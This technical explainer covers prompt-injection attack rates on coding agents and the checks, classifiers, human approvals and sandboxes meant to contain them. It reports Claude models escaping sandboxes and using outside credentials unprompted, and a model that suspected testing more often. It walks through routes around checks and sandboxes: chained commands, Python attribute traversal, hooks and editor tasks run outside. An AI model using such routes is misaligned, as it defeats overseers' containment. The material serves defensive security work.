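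| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strongest attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
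| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 scenarios with coding, tools and graphical interfaces | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same 28 scenarios | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | – | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) | Digital Applied |

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were given the same test, so Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 is clear, but its lead over Opus 4.5 is harder to judge. Anthropic developed the 28-scenario test with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes to replace an older one that had become too easy for Claude models.

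The setting can affect an agent's resistance to attack more than the model does. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but when it used a graphical interface, attacks succeeded in most cases after 200 attempts, even with safeguards. The graphical interface result is the relevant one for a company whose coding agent also operates a desktop.

OpenAI's models also seem to have improved. The Decoder's report on Opus 4.5 gives attack rates of up to 92% for competitors such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The later GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent AgentDojo tests described earlier, although those attacks were static.

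### How a low rate grows with repeated attempts

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For Opus 4.5, *p* is 0.047, so the formula gives 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, for ten attempts and about 99% for 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. For Opus 5, a rate of 0.2% per attempt would grow to about 3% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

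The measured rates are lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks succeeded half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the average success rate would be 5% after one attempt and 10% after 100, because every attempt in those nine would still fail. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success in every scenario, the rate after 100 attempts would be over 99%.

If an attacker learns from failures, the attempts are not independent, and later ones can have a better chance of success than the first, so the formula can instead give too low a figure. An attacker can also look for the one weak scenario among the ten, and the average over all ten understates the risk to anyone running that one.

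Some attackers need only one attempt per victim. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned project and each has a 0.2% chance of following the instructions, the attacker can expect about 20 successes. That average holds even if the agents don't fail independently, but agents that use the same model for similar tasks are likely to fail together, so the same text might compromise none of them or several hundred.

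### Can the rates be compared?

Rates from different studies are usually not comparable, even when the prompts are the same. *Breaking the Code* took its 182 empty-folder tasks from an older benchmark, RMCBench, which the RedCodeAgent study also used. In the RedCodeAgent study, plain prompts had a success rate of 19% on OpenCodeInterpreter and 66% on ReAct. *Breaking the Code* used OpenHands and found rates of 23% for OpenAI's o1 and 78% for DeepSeek-R1.

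The models and frameworks account for some of this range, but the studies also use "attack success rate" to mean different things. For these prompts, Guo and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and counted almost every other reply as a success. Saha and colleagues counted a reply only if their judge considered its code harmful. In RedCode's execution test, the code had to run and have the intended effect.

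Even the effect of the agent is hard to isolate. Saha and colleagues ran three agents on the 182 tasks to show that the pattern isn't specific to OpenHands. Harmful-code rates were similar, at 28% to 32%, but the Codex agent had to use a different model from the other two.

The prompts also vary in what they ask for. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts from 2023 to 2025, leaving out benchmarks that measure capability or robustness instead of refusal. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes an attempt to sort 3,133 prompts from four such sets by majority vote among five language models. About half of the prompts (1,554) were classed as requests for code. Another 388 were classed as requests for knowledge, which a model answers with an explanation rather than a runnable program. A refusal rate over the whole pool would therefore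 mix refusals to write code with refusals to share knowledge.

The safest comparisons are between models in the same test, with the same agent, safeguards and number of attempts.

### What low rates leave out

The browser result of zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but it doesn't rule out occasional successful attacks. If the true success rate were 1%, 129 independent trials would still produce no successes about 27% of the time.

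Benchmarks also contain only the attacks that someone thought to include. Willison (2026) reports that Rehberger, who published the DeepSeek attack, claims an 80% success rate for a new attack on Claude Code with Opus 5, in the automatic mode that Anthropic relies on to protect users from prompt injection. This attack was chosen because it works, so its success rate can't be averaged with results from a benchmark of 1,130 attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works.

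Agents can also run harmful code when nobody has attacked them or asked for anything harmful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. These cases would not show up in a refusal rate or an injection rate, because no malicious person was involved.

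Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a separate Anthropic test for this kind of behaviour, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model can solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate in ordinary use could be higher than 3.1%.

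## What can be checked before code runs?

The software around an agent can determine exactly which program a command will start and with which arguments, but it can only estimate what that program will do. Computer scientists have proved that no checker can correctly predict the behaviour of every possible program. A model's own refusals are also unreliable, so developers combine several checks that miss different problems.

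### One command and five checks

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests, and the model replies with the command `make test`. This command runs whatever is listed under `test` in a project file called the Makefile. Normally that just starts the tests, but a stranger's recent contribution to this project has added a line that also runs a new script.

| Check | What it examines | What it can't know before the command runs |
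|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The program (`make`) and its argument (`test`) | What the project has defined `test` to mean |
| List of permitted commands | Whether `make test` is on the list | Whether the Makefile is still the one the developer had in mind when adding the entry |
| Static analysis | The Makefile and the scripts it names, if the scanner opens them | What a script will download, or values that exist only while it runs |
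| Risk classifier | The command and part of the session | What is in files that the classifier doesn't receive |
| Human approval | The text in the dialog, which the developer compares with what they wanted | What the new script does, unless the developer opens it |

All five checks could let this command through, because it is short, common and exactly what the developer asked for, and the danger is in a file that the command doesn't mention. Even a scanner that reads every file in the project can miss code that arrives later, as it did through a DNS entry in the 0DIN demonstration.

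### Why matching the text of a command is weak

A shell accepts several commands on one line. If an agent's software approves any line that begins with `git status`, which only lists changed files, it also approves `git status && make test`, which runs `make test` if `git status` succeeds. Some of the agents in *Takedown* had flaws of this kind.

According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex parses a shell command line before applying the user's rules. If the line contains only plain words joined by simple operators such as `&&`, Codex splits it into separate commands, compares each one with the rules and applies the strictest result. It treats a line with variables, wildcards, redirected output or loops as one call to the shell and doesn't try to interpret it. A rule that permits `git status` therefore doesn't match such a line, even if the line includes that command.

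Splitting the line doesn't help if a permitted program can start other programs. `find` searches for files, but one of its options deletes every file it finds and another runs a program on each. `watch` repeats whatever command follows it. Claude Code handles these cases separately, and Anthropic says the tool offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow. This approach depends on someone knowing the dangerous options of every permitted program. Meged's attack showed that Anthropic's 23 checks for command injection missed one such option in git.

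Interpreters are the extreme case, because permission to run `python` is permission to run any Python program. Many users grant it to avoid approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, but it is unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with rules. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff allowed every command that starts with `python`.

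Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still, because the same action can take many forms. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, a rule against opening login keys with Claude Code's file-reading tool doesn't stop a shell command from printing the same file. The slides describe such rules as guardrails against accidents. These lists also can't control a program that is already running. Claude Code applies its permission rules before a tool runs, whereas the operating system enforces sandbox limits on the command and every program it starts, according to guidance from the University of Vermont.

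### Starting one program without a shell

Developers can avoid many of these problems by not using a shell. Suppose the spreadsheet company wants its agent to count the lines in an uploaded file. The company could add the file's name to the line-counting command `wc -l` and have a shell run the result. But a semicolon separates commands in a shell, so if the name contained one, the shell could run the rest of the name as a second command.

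Operating systems also let one program start another directly, with a list of separate arguments. In Python, the company could write `subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/wc", "-l", "--", name])`. No shell interprets the list, so a semicolon in the name is an ordinary character and `wc` looks for a file with that name. `wc` treats anything after the two hyphens as a file name, not an option. The company's code fixes everything except the name, and it can check that the file belongs to the customer.

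This is a structured tool call, and it enforces a real limit because `wc` never runs the text it counts. Fixing the arguments of `make test` would limit much less, since `make` runs whatever the Makefile contains. The project could compare the Makefile and its scripts with a reviewed copy before every run, which would catch the stranger's line. But the tests are programs too, and in an active project they change constantly, often because the agent has just rewritten them.

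### What static scanners find in generated code

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Bandit inspects the syntax tree of a Python program and Semgrep matches patterns in the source code. CodeQL also follows data from one function to another. Researchers have applied this technique, called taint tracking, to agents' own software.

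Static analysis tools miss a lot in generated code and often disagree. *Static Analysis Guidance* cites earlier work in which Semgrep and CodeQL frequently disagreed with human experts. *PurpCode* (2025) compared CodeQL with Amazon's CodeGuru on code from several models. CodeGuru identified 11 of 25 critical types of weakness and CodeQL identified four, and a manual check found false alarms among the problems CodeQL reported most often. Some of the 25 types may not have occurred in the code at all, so these counts aren't detection rates. But *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), which used GPT-4o as a second reviewer, also found that CodeQL covered only some of the weaknesses being studied.

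A language model can find flaws that no rule describes. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free version of Semgrep, a rule-based scanner, found none of four known flaws in website plugins and reported 19 other issues. A model-based reviewer found three of the four, but it caught each one at most 63% of the time, so a single review could easily miss one. The sample is tiny, the plugins weren't written by an agent, and better rules might have helped Semgrep. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compared three models with three established scanners on a larger benchmark. The models found at least as many flaws as the scanners, but the scanners were better at avoiding false alarms.

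These studies mostly measure how well a tool finds programming mistakes, which is a different task from recognising an attacker's code. A query that reads another customer's orders may contain no programming mistakes. To flag it, a scanner would need a rule, written by the company, about whose orders the agent may read.

Scanning agent software took from under a second with Agent Audit to more than four hours for some CodeQL queries. Scanning a generated script of 50 lines would take far less time, but the slower tools would be impractical for scanning the whole project before every command.

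### How a risk classifier decides

Claude Code and Codex can now send a proposed action to a second model, which approves or blocks it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process for Claude Code:

1. Read-only tools and edits inside the project go ahead without review. So do commands that match a user's narrow permission rules, but auto mode ignores broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
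2. A classifier gives a quick yes or no on everything else, including most shell commands. It leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the same model looks again and reasons step by step before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is present, it stops.

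The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Text that an attacker puts in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. This also leaves the classifier with less information. It can read a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the record of that action includes the script. It doesn't receive the contents of a Makefile that was already in the project, so it has to judge `make test` largely by the developer's request. However, one default rule blocks running code from outside repositories.

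According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer examines only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, such as contacting the network or editing files elsewhere. It also reads relevant tool results, which gives it more context but exposes it to hostile text. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 720 needed review, and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

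| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 83% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 89% | Anthropic |
| Codex | Synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 90.3% | Trębacz and colleagues |
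| Codex | Synthetic injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The quick first stage of the Claude Code classifier would, by itself, have wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%. Codex's reviewer rejected 0.9% of a sample of actions that users had approved, though perhaps users shouldn't have approved some of them.

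The 83% is the most realistic figure in the table because it comes from real cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history.

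Neither company gives the delay in seconds. Anthropic limits it by reasoning only about actions that the first stage flags, and OpenAI monitors it.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because the same models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without it. The Codex result is more informative about automatic review, because Auto-review stopped many attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol had not, lowering the attack success rate from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

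Rehberger's later attack on auto mode shows that such tests can't cover every attack. Willison adds that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose agents at a company run 100,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous, and a check catches 90% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches nine dangerous commands and misses one, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

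In general, if a share *p* of commands is dangerous, and the check catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Cutting *f* to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, so one alarm in 12 would be real. The share of dangerous commands matters just as much. If one command in 100 were dangerous, perhaps because the agents worked on hostile repositories, almost half the alarms from the original check would be real, but the check would miss 100 dangerous commands instead of one.

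If every alarm goes to a person, that person may see over 100 harmless commands for each dangerous one and learn to approve them all. This is a good reason for both products to return a blocked action to the agent first, because the agent can then retry after a false alarm without interrupting anyone.

### What human approval adds

A developer knows what they wanted, which no program can read directly, but to check a command they also have to understand it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that developers can usually read shell commands, but that office workers using Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general computer tasks, shouldn't be expected to judge them.

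Even developers stop reading permission requests if the agent asks too often. Anthropic gave this "approval fatigue" as a reason for adding a sandbox to Claude Code (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). Constant requests slowed users down, and the process became less safe when they stopped paying attention. The agent can now run commands inside the sandbox and asks permission only when it needs something outside it. This reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but the figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

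Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. They worked on a coding task without knowing what Anthropic was measuring, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command that the software would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

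Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. People might be more careful with their own projects than in a test, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its check is better, but the gap is very large. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so a person's attention may be better spent on a few larger decisions.

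Both human and automatic approval fail if an attacker persuades the user to give the hostile instruction. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the request came from the user, a check that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect.

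Approval is increasingly automatic. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In Codex, Auto-review replaces the person who would otherwise approve actions outside the sandbox, and OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

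### Two findings from July 2026

The AI Now Institute's attack on agents that review third-party code also got past the automatic checks in Claude Code and Codex. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about the finding, although it fell outside their disclosure policies.

Wiz found that confirmation dialogs in six coding agents could misrepresent the change a developer was approving or appear after the change had taken effect. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the problem critical or high severity and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the folder and approved the edit. But it added a warning around the same time, and current versions of Claude Code no longer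 behave this way. Wiz has no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

Anthropic's argument assumes that the developer knew what they were approving. If the dialog hides the real target of an edit, a click shows only that the developer approved the description in the dialog.

### Which checks can enforce a rule?

A check can enforce a rule if it examines everything needed to decide whether the rule is met and nothing can run without passing it. Code that starts `wc` directly qualifies, because the model can't choose another program. A parser that accepts only numbers also qualifies, as does a list of exact allowed commands if the programs on it can't start other programs.

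A rule's guarantee covers only what the rule describes. A list that permits only `make test` can guarantee that the agent starts nothing else, but it can't limit what the Makefile starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before a call to an external tool if the tool's label marks the call as destructive. A destructive tool with a missing or false label could therefore avoid that prompt.

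Static scanners, risk classifiers and human reviewers make harmful code less likely to run but don't rule it out. This applies even to the actions that Anthropic calls "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address. The classifier is supposed never to approve these, but it can only block the ones it recognises. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect reviewers of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees, and Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Programs like `make` need an enforceable limit on what the code can reach while it runs.

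## Which sandboxes contain code, and how do they fail?

A sandbox can limit what `make test` reaches even if nobody has read the Makefile. Sandboxes differ in how much the code inside them shares with the host machine, and the less it shares, the harder it is to break out. But an attack can also succeed without breaking out, if the agent writes something that a program outside the sandbox later acts on. In July 2026 a security company published seven escapes from the sandboxes of popular coding agents, and four worked this way.

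### What enforces the limit

Almost everything a program does outside its own memory goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, contact the network or start another program, the program sends the kernel a request known as a system call. Most sandboxes limit which of these requests the kernel grants, or put another layer between the program and the kernel.

| Boundary | What enforces the limit | What the code shares with the host | What an escape requires |
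|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | Checks inside the interpreter | The agent's process, memory and permissions | A permitted object that leads to a forbidden function |
| Operating-system process rules | The host's kernel | The kernel, and usually many files | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules |
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel, and any folders or services the operator passes in | A kernel flaw or an overly generous setting |
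| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The host's kernel, through far fewer kinds of request | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the layer beneath it |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The processor and the virtualisation software | The hardware, and any shared folders | A flaw in the virtualisation software, the host kernel or the processor |
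| WebAssembly | The program that runs the WebAssembly code | The host program's process, and the functions it supplies | A flaw in that program, or a supplied function that does too much |

### Why restrictions inside Python are fragile

smolagents is a library from Hugging Face for agents that act by writing Python. It can run their code in a restricted interpreter, which checks each program and permits only certain modules. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes a flaw in version 1.14.0 that let attackers get past these checks and run code on the host. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-5120*, they could do this with modules and functions that the interpreter allowed. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting smolagents package* (2025) traces the flaw to `evaluate_name`, one of the interpreter's own functions.

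A list of permitted modules is hard to get right because Python modules contain references to one another. If a harmless statistics module imports a module that can start programs, the second module usually becomes an attribute of the first. An interpreter that checks only import statements blocks a direct import of the dangerous module but lets a program reach it through the statistics module. PandasAI's filter had this weakness.

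Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0, but code could still escape the interpreter through a second one. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) describes this second flaw, CVE-2025-9959, which affects every version before 1.21.0. The interpreter did not fully check attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores. Python uses these names for its internal links between classes, which the attacks on Semantic Kernel and Jinja also followed. JFrog notes that an attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the hostile code, but this is realistic for any agent that reads strangers' files.

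An interpreter that accepts only arithmetic avoids these problems, but agents usually need more of Python, and the checker has to cover each added feature. Code that escapes the interpreter also runs in the agent's process, with the agent's keys and permissions, so a restricted interpreter that runs untrusted code needs to be inside another sandbox.

### Process rules and containers

With operating-system process rules, the agent's software starts each command under a policy, and the kernel enforces that policy on the command and every program it starts. The stranger's script in the Makefile would still run, but it couldn't add a login key to the developer's home folder if the policy allowed writes only inside the project.

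macOS has a built-in framework for such policies called Seatbelt. On Linux, agents often use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the machine, in which some folders are read-only or missing. seccomp, a feature of the Linux kernel, can also block particular system calls. The code still talks to the host's kernel in both cases, so a flaw in a part of the kernel that the code can reach may let it out.

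Containers use largely the same Linux features as bubblewrap. The main difference is that a container has its own files and tools, and doesn't include the host's files unless the operator shares them. This makes it easier to keep credentials away from the code, but the shared kernel is no harder to attack. On a Mac or Windows PC, Linux containers normally run inside a virtual machine, which adds another boundary.

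Bubblewrap can't set up part of its isolation inside a container that lacks special privileges. Claude Code has a setting that gets around this, but Anthropic warns that it considerably weakens the sandbox and should only be used if something else provides the isolation. OpenAI advises Codex users to rely on the container for isolation and turn off Codex's own sandbox. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

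### gVisor, virtual machines and WebAssembly

gVisor handles a program's system calls itself and makes a much smaller range of requests to the host's kernel. Hostile code therefore has to attack gVisor before it can attack most of the host. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat service. That code never runs on the user's computer, so the main purpose is to protect Anthropic's servers and to keep customers' data separate.

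A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps keep its memory separate from the host's. Firecracker, which creates very small virtual machines, emulates only a few devices, so it gives an attacker less code to exploit than software that emulates a whole computer. Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation of the options for Claude Code.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a virtual machine on the user's own computer. The machine can access the folder the user selects and a `.claude` folder, but nothing else on the host. At first, the whole agent ran inside the machine, so Cowork was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out, and only the code that the agent runs stays inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to reach programs such as databases on the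 host. Anthropic considers the effect of moving the agent minimal. That seems right for generated code, which still runs in the machine, but users now have to trust a local MCP server as they would any other program they install.

WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers and other programs can run. A WebAssembly program can use only its own memory and the functions its host supplies, so it can't open a file unless the host gives it a function for that. This resembles Cloudflare's design, in which generated code could call only approved functions. The drawback is that software has to be compiled for WebAssembly. WebAssembly could suit the spreadsheet company if the Python libraries it needs are available in that form. A coding agent would have more trouble because it constantly starts compilers, package managers and other ordinary programs.

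### What isolation costs

Anthropic compares the overhead of its three designs but gives no timings. Claude Code's process rules add little delay, claude.ai has to start a container, and Cowork has to boot a full virtual machine.

Start-up times for different sandboxing technologies are hard to compare unless they were measured on the same machine with the same task. One timing may stop when the kernel is running, while another includes loading Python and its libraries. A cloud provider may also start machines in advance, which hides the delay from the customer but still uses memory.

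A sandbox that took one second to start would add 50% to a two-second spreadsheet calculation but less than 0.03% to an hour of programming. The slowdown while code is running also depends on the task. A program that mostly does arithmetic makes few system calls, so gVisor should slow it down very little. Installing packages can involve thousands of small files, and each operation on them may have to pass through gVisor's extra kernel.

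Compatibility problems are better documented. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers can't connect from inside it because they ignore the proxy that all its network traffic must use. On macOS, some tools written in Go fail to verify secure connections. Problems like these encourage users to run commands outside the sandbox, so poor compatibility can also weaken security.

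Stronger isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their endpoint security software, which detects attacks on employees' computers, couldn't inspect the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both apply process rules to the commands an agent runs. The table compares Claude Code as of October 2026 with Codex as of May and June 2026, when OpenAI published the versions of *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions* used here.

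| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux, and Linux inside Windows (WSL2) | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows itself | No sandbox | Separate user accounts and firewall rules, or a weaker fallback |
| Files that commands can change | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The working folder, temporary folders and any folders the user adds |
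| Network | No outside address until the user or a rule allows it | Off |
| Outside the sandbox | Claude's own file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and computer use, and actions approved to leave the sandbox |

By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. Codex's usual mode also allows reading almost anywhere. Both sandboxes mainly restrict writing and network access, and the user has to block sensitive files separately.

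The products also behave differently when isolation isn't available. If a user has turned on Claude Code's sandbox but a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default, though a setting makes it exit instead. Codex on macOS doesn't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. OpenAI says that Codex on Linux warns at startup if bubblewrap is missing and tries a bundled substitute.

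On Linux, Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which are local channels that programs use to exchange data. WSL2 uses such a socket to start Windows programs, so without the filter, a sandboxed command could start a program on the Windows side, where Claude Code has no sandbox.

A rule for sandboxed commands doesn't necessarily apply to the rest of the agent. In Claude Code, a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool. Microsoft exploited a similar gap when it used that tool to get a project's key from the GitHub version of Claude Code. Anthropic says the command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work, and recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

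### How users widen the boundary

If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user usually has to approve the retry, but a rule that already allows the command also covers the retry. So a developer who allows all `make` commands to avoid prompts also allows `make test` to run outside the sandbox after a failure. A strict mode turns these retries off.

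Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns against patterns that match an interpreter or a script in the working folder, because Claude could rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access. Unless an administrator or the user has locked the sandbox, a project's own settings file can add commands to the list, so a stranger's repository can weaken the sandbox around its own code. The listed commands still go through the normal permission checks.

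In Codex, a user can add writable folders, turn on the network or choose full access, which removes the sandbox. OpenAI says that rules allowing a command also let it run outside the sandbox. The broad Python rules among OpenAI's own staff therefore let any Python program run with the user's full permissions, which is more serious than a few missed approval prompts.

Cowork's first design had no such exceptions. The whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it was allowed to run a command without isolation. This is safer for people who can't tell whether a shell command is dangerous, but it would frustrate a developer who needs Docker.

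### Building a sandbox on Windows

Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, its Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI couldn't use a ready-made one. AppContainer, Windows's built-in application sandbox, is designed for programs whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may start any developer tool. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated the agent from the user's files and tools, and it isn't available on Windows Home.

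OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex controlled which files commands could change by using an identity that existed only for the sandbox. Before a command could change a file, Windows checked that both the user and the sandbox's identity (or one of two general identities) had permission. Codex gave that identity permission to write in the working folder, but not in `.git` or Codex's own settings folders.

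This version couldn't reliably block network access. It pointed common tools at a dead address through their settings, but a program could ignore those settings and open its own connection. Windows Firewall could block a program or a user account, but it couldn't target only the processes with the sandbox's special identity. A rule against Python would have cut off network access for all of the user's Python programs, and a rule against the user would have cut it off for everything they ran.

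The current version of Codex's Windows sandbox creates two Windows accounts for sandboxed commands, and the firewall blocks all outbound connections from one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights. The first version, which has weak network protection, remains as a fallback for people without those rights. Wiesen says it was never designed to withstand hostile code, so someone who uses Codex on strangers' repositories should choose the version with separate accounts.

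### Three classes of failure

A sandbox can fail because its boundary has a flaw, because its settings allow too much, or because a program outside the sandbox acts on files that the sandboxed code wrote. This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings by the security company Pillar about Codex, Cursor and two Google products, Gemini CLI and the code editor Antigravity. Pillar sorts the findings into four types, but they also fit two of the three classes above.

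| Product | What went wrong | Class | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The macOS policy allowed anything it didn't explicitly block | Settings | Google accepted the report but downgraded it |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's background service | Settings | Fixed |
| Codex | A Git command counted as safe because of its name, whatever its options | Settings | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a reward for a high-severity bug |
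| Cursor | The agent changed a project's Python interpreter, which an editor extension then ran | Outside program | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder not called `.git` got past the sandbox's rules | Outside program | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The agent could write hooks that Cursor ran outside the sandbox | Outside program | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The agent wrote an editor task that later ran on the host | Outside program | Google accepted the report but downgraded it |

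As Pillar describes them, none of the seven needed a kernel flaw, which suggests that an attacker can often find an easier route. This doesn't mean that kernel flaws are rare, since Pillar was studying coding agents and may not have looked for any. Pillar sells software that monitors the easier routes, but the vendors' fixes support its findings.

### Flaws in the boundary

The two smolagents escapes and the four escapes from Jinja's template sandbox belong in this class. In each case, the code got past a check meant to stop it.

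A boundary can also fail when two parts of a system interpret the same path differently. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. If software approves a path inside a permitted folder before following a symbolic link in it, the code may reach files outside that folder. Anthropic therefore recommends following links first and then checking the resulting path.

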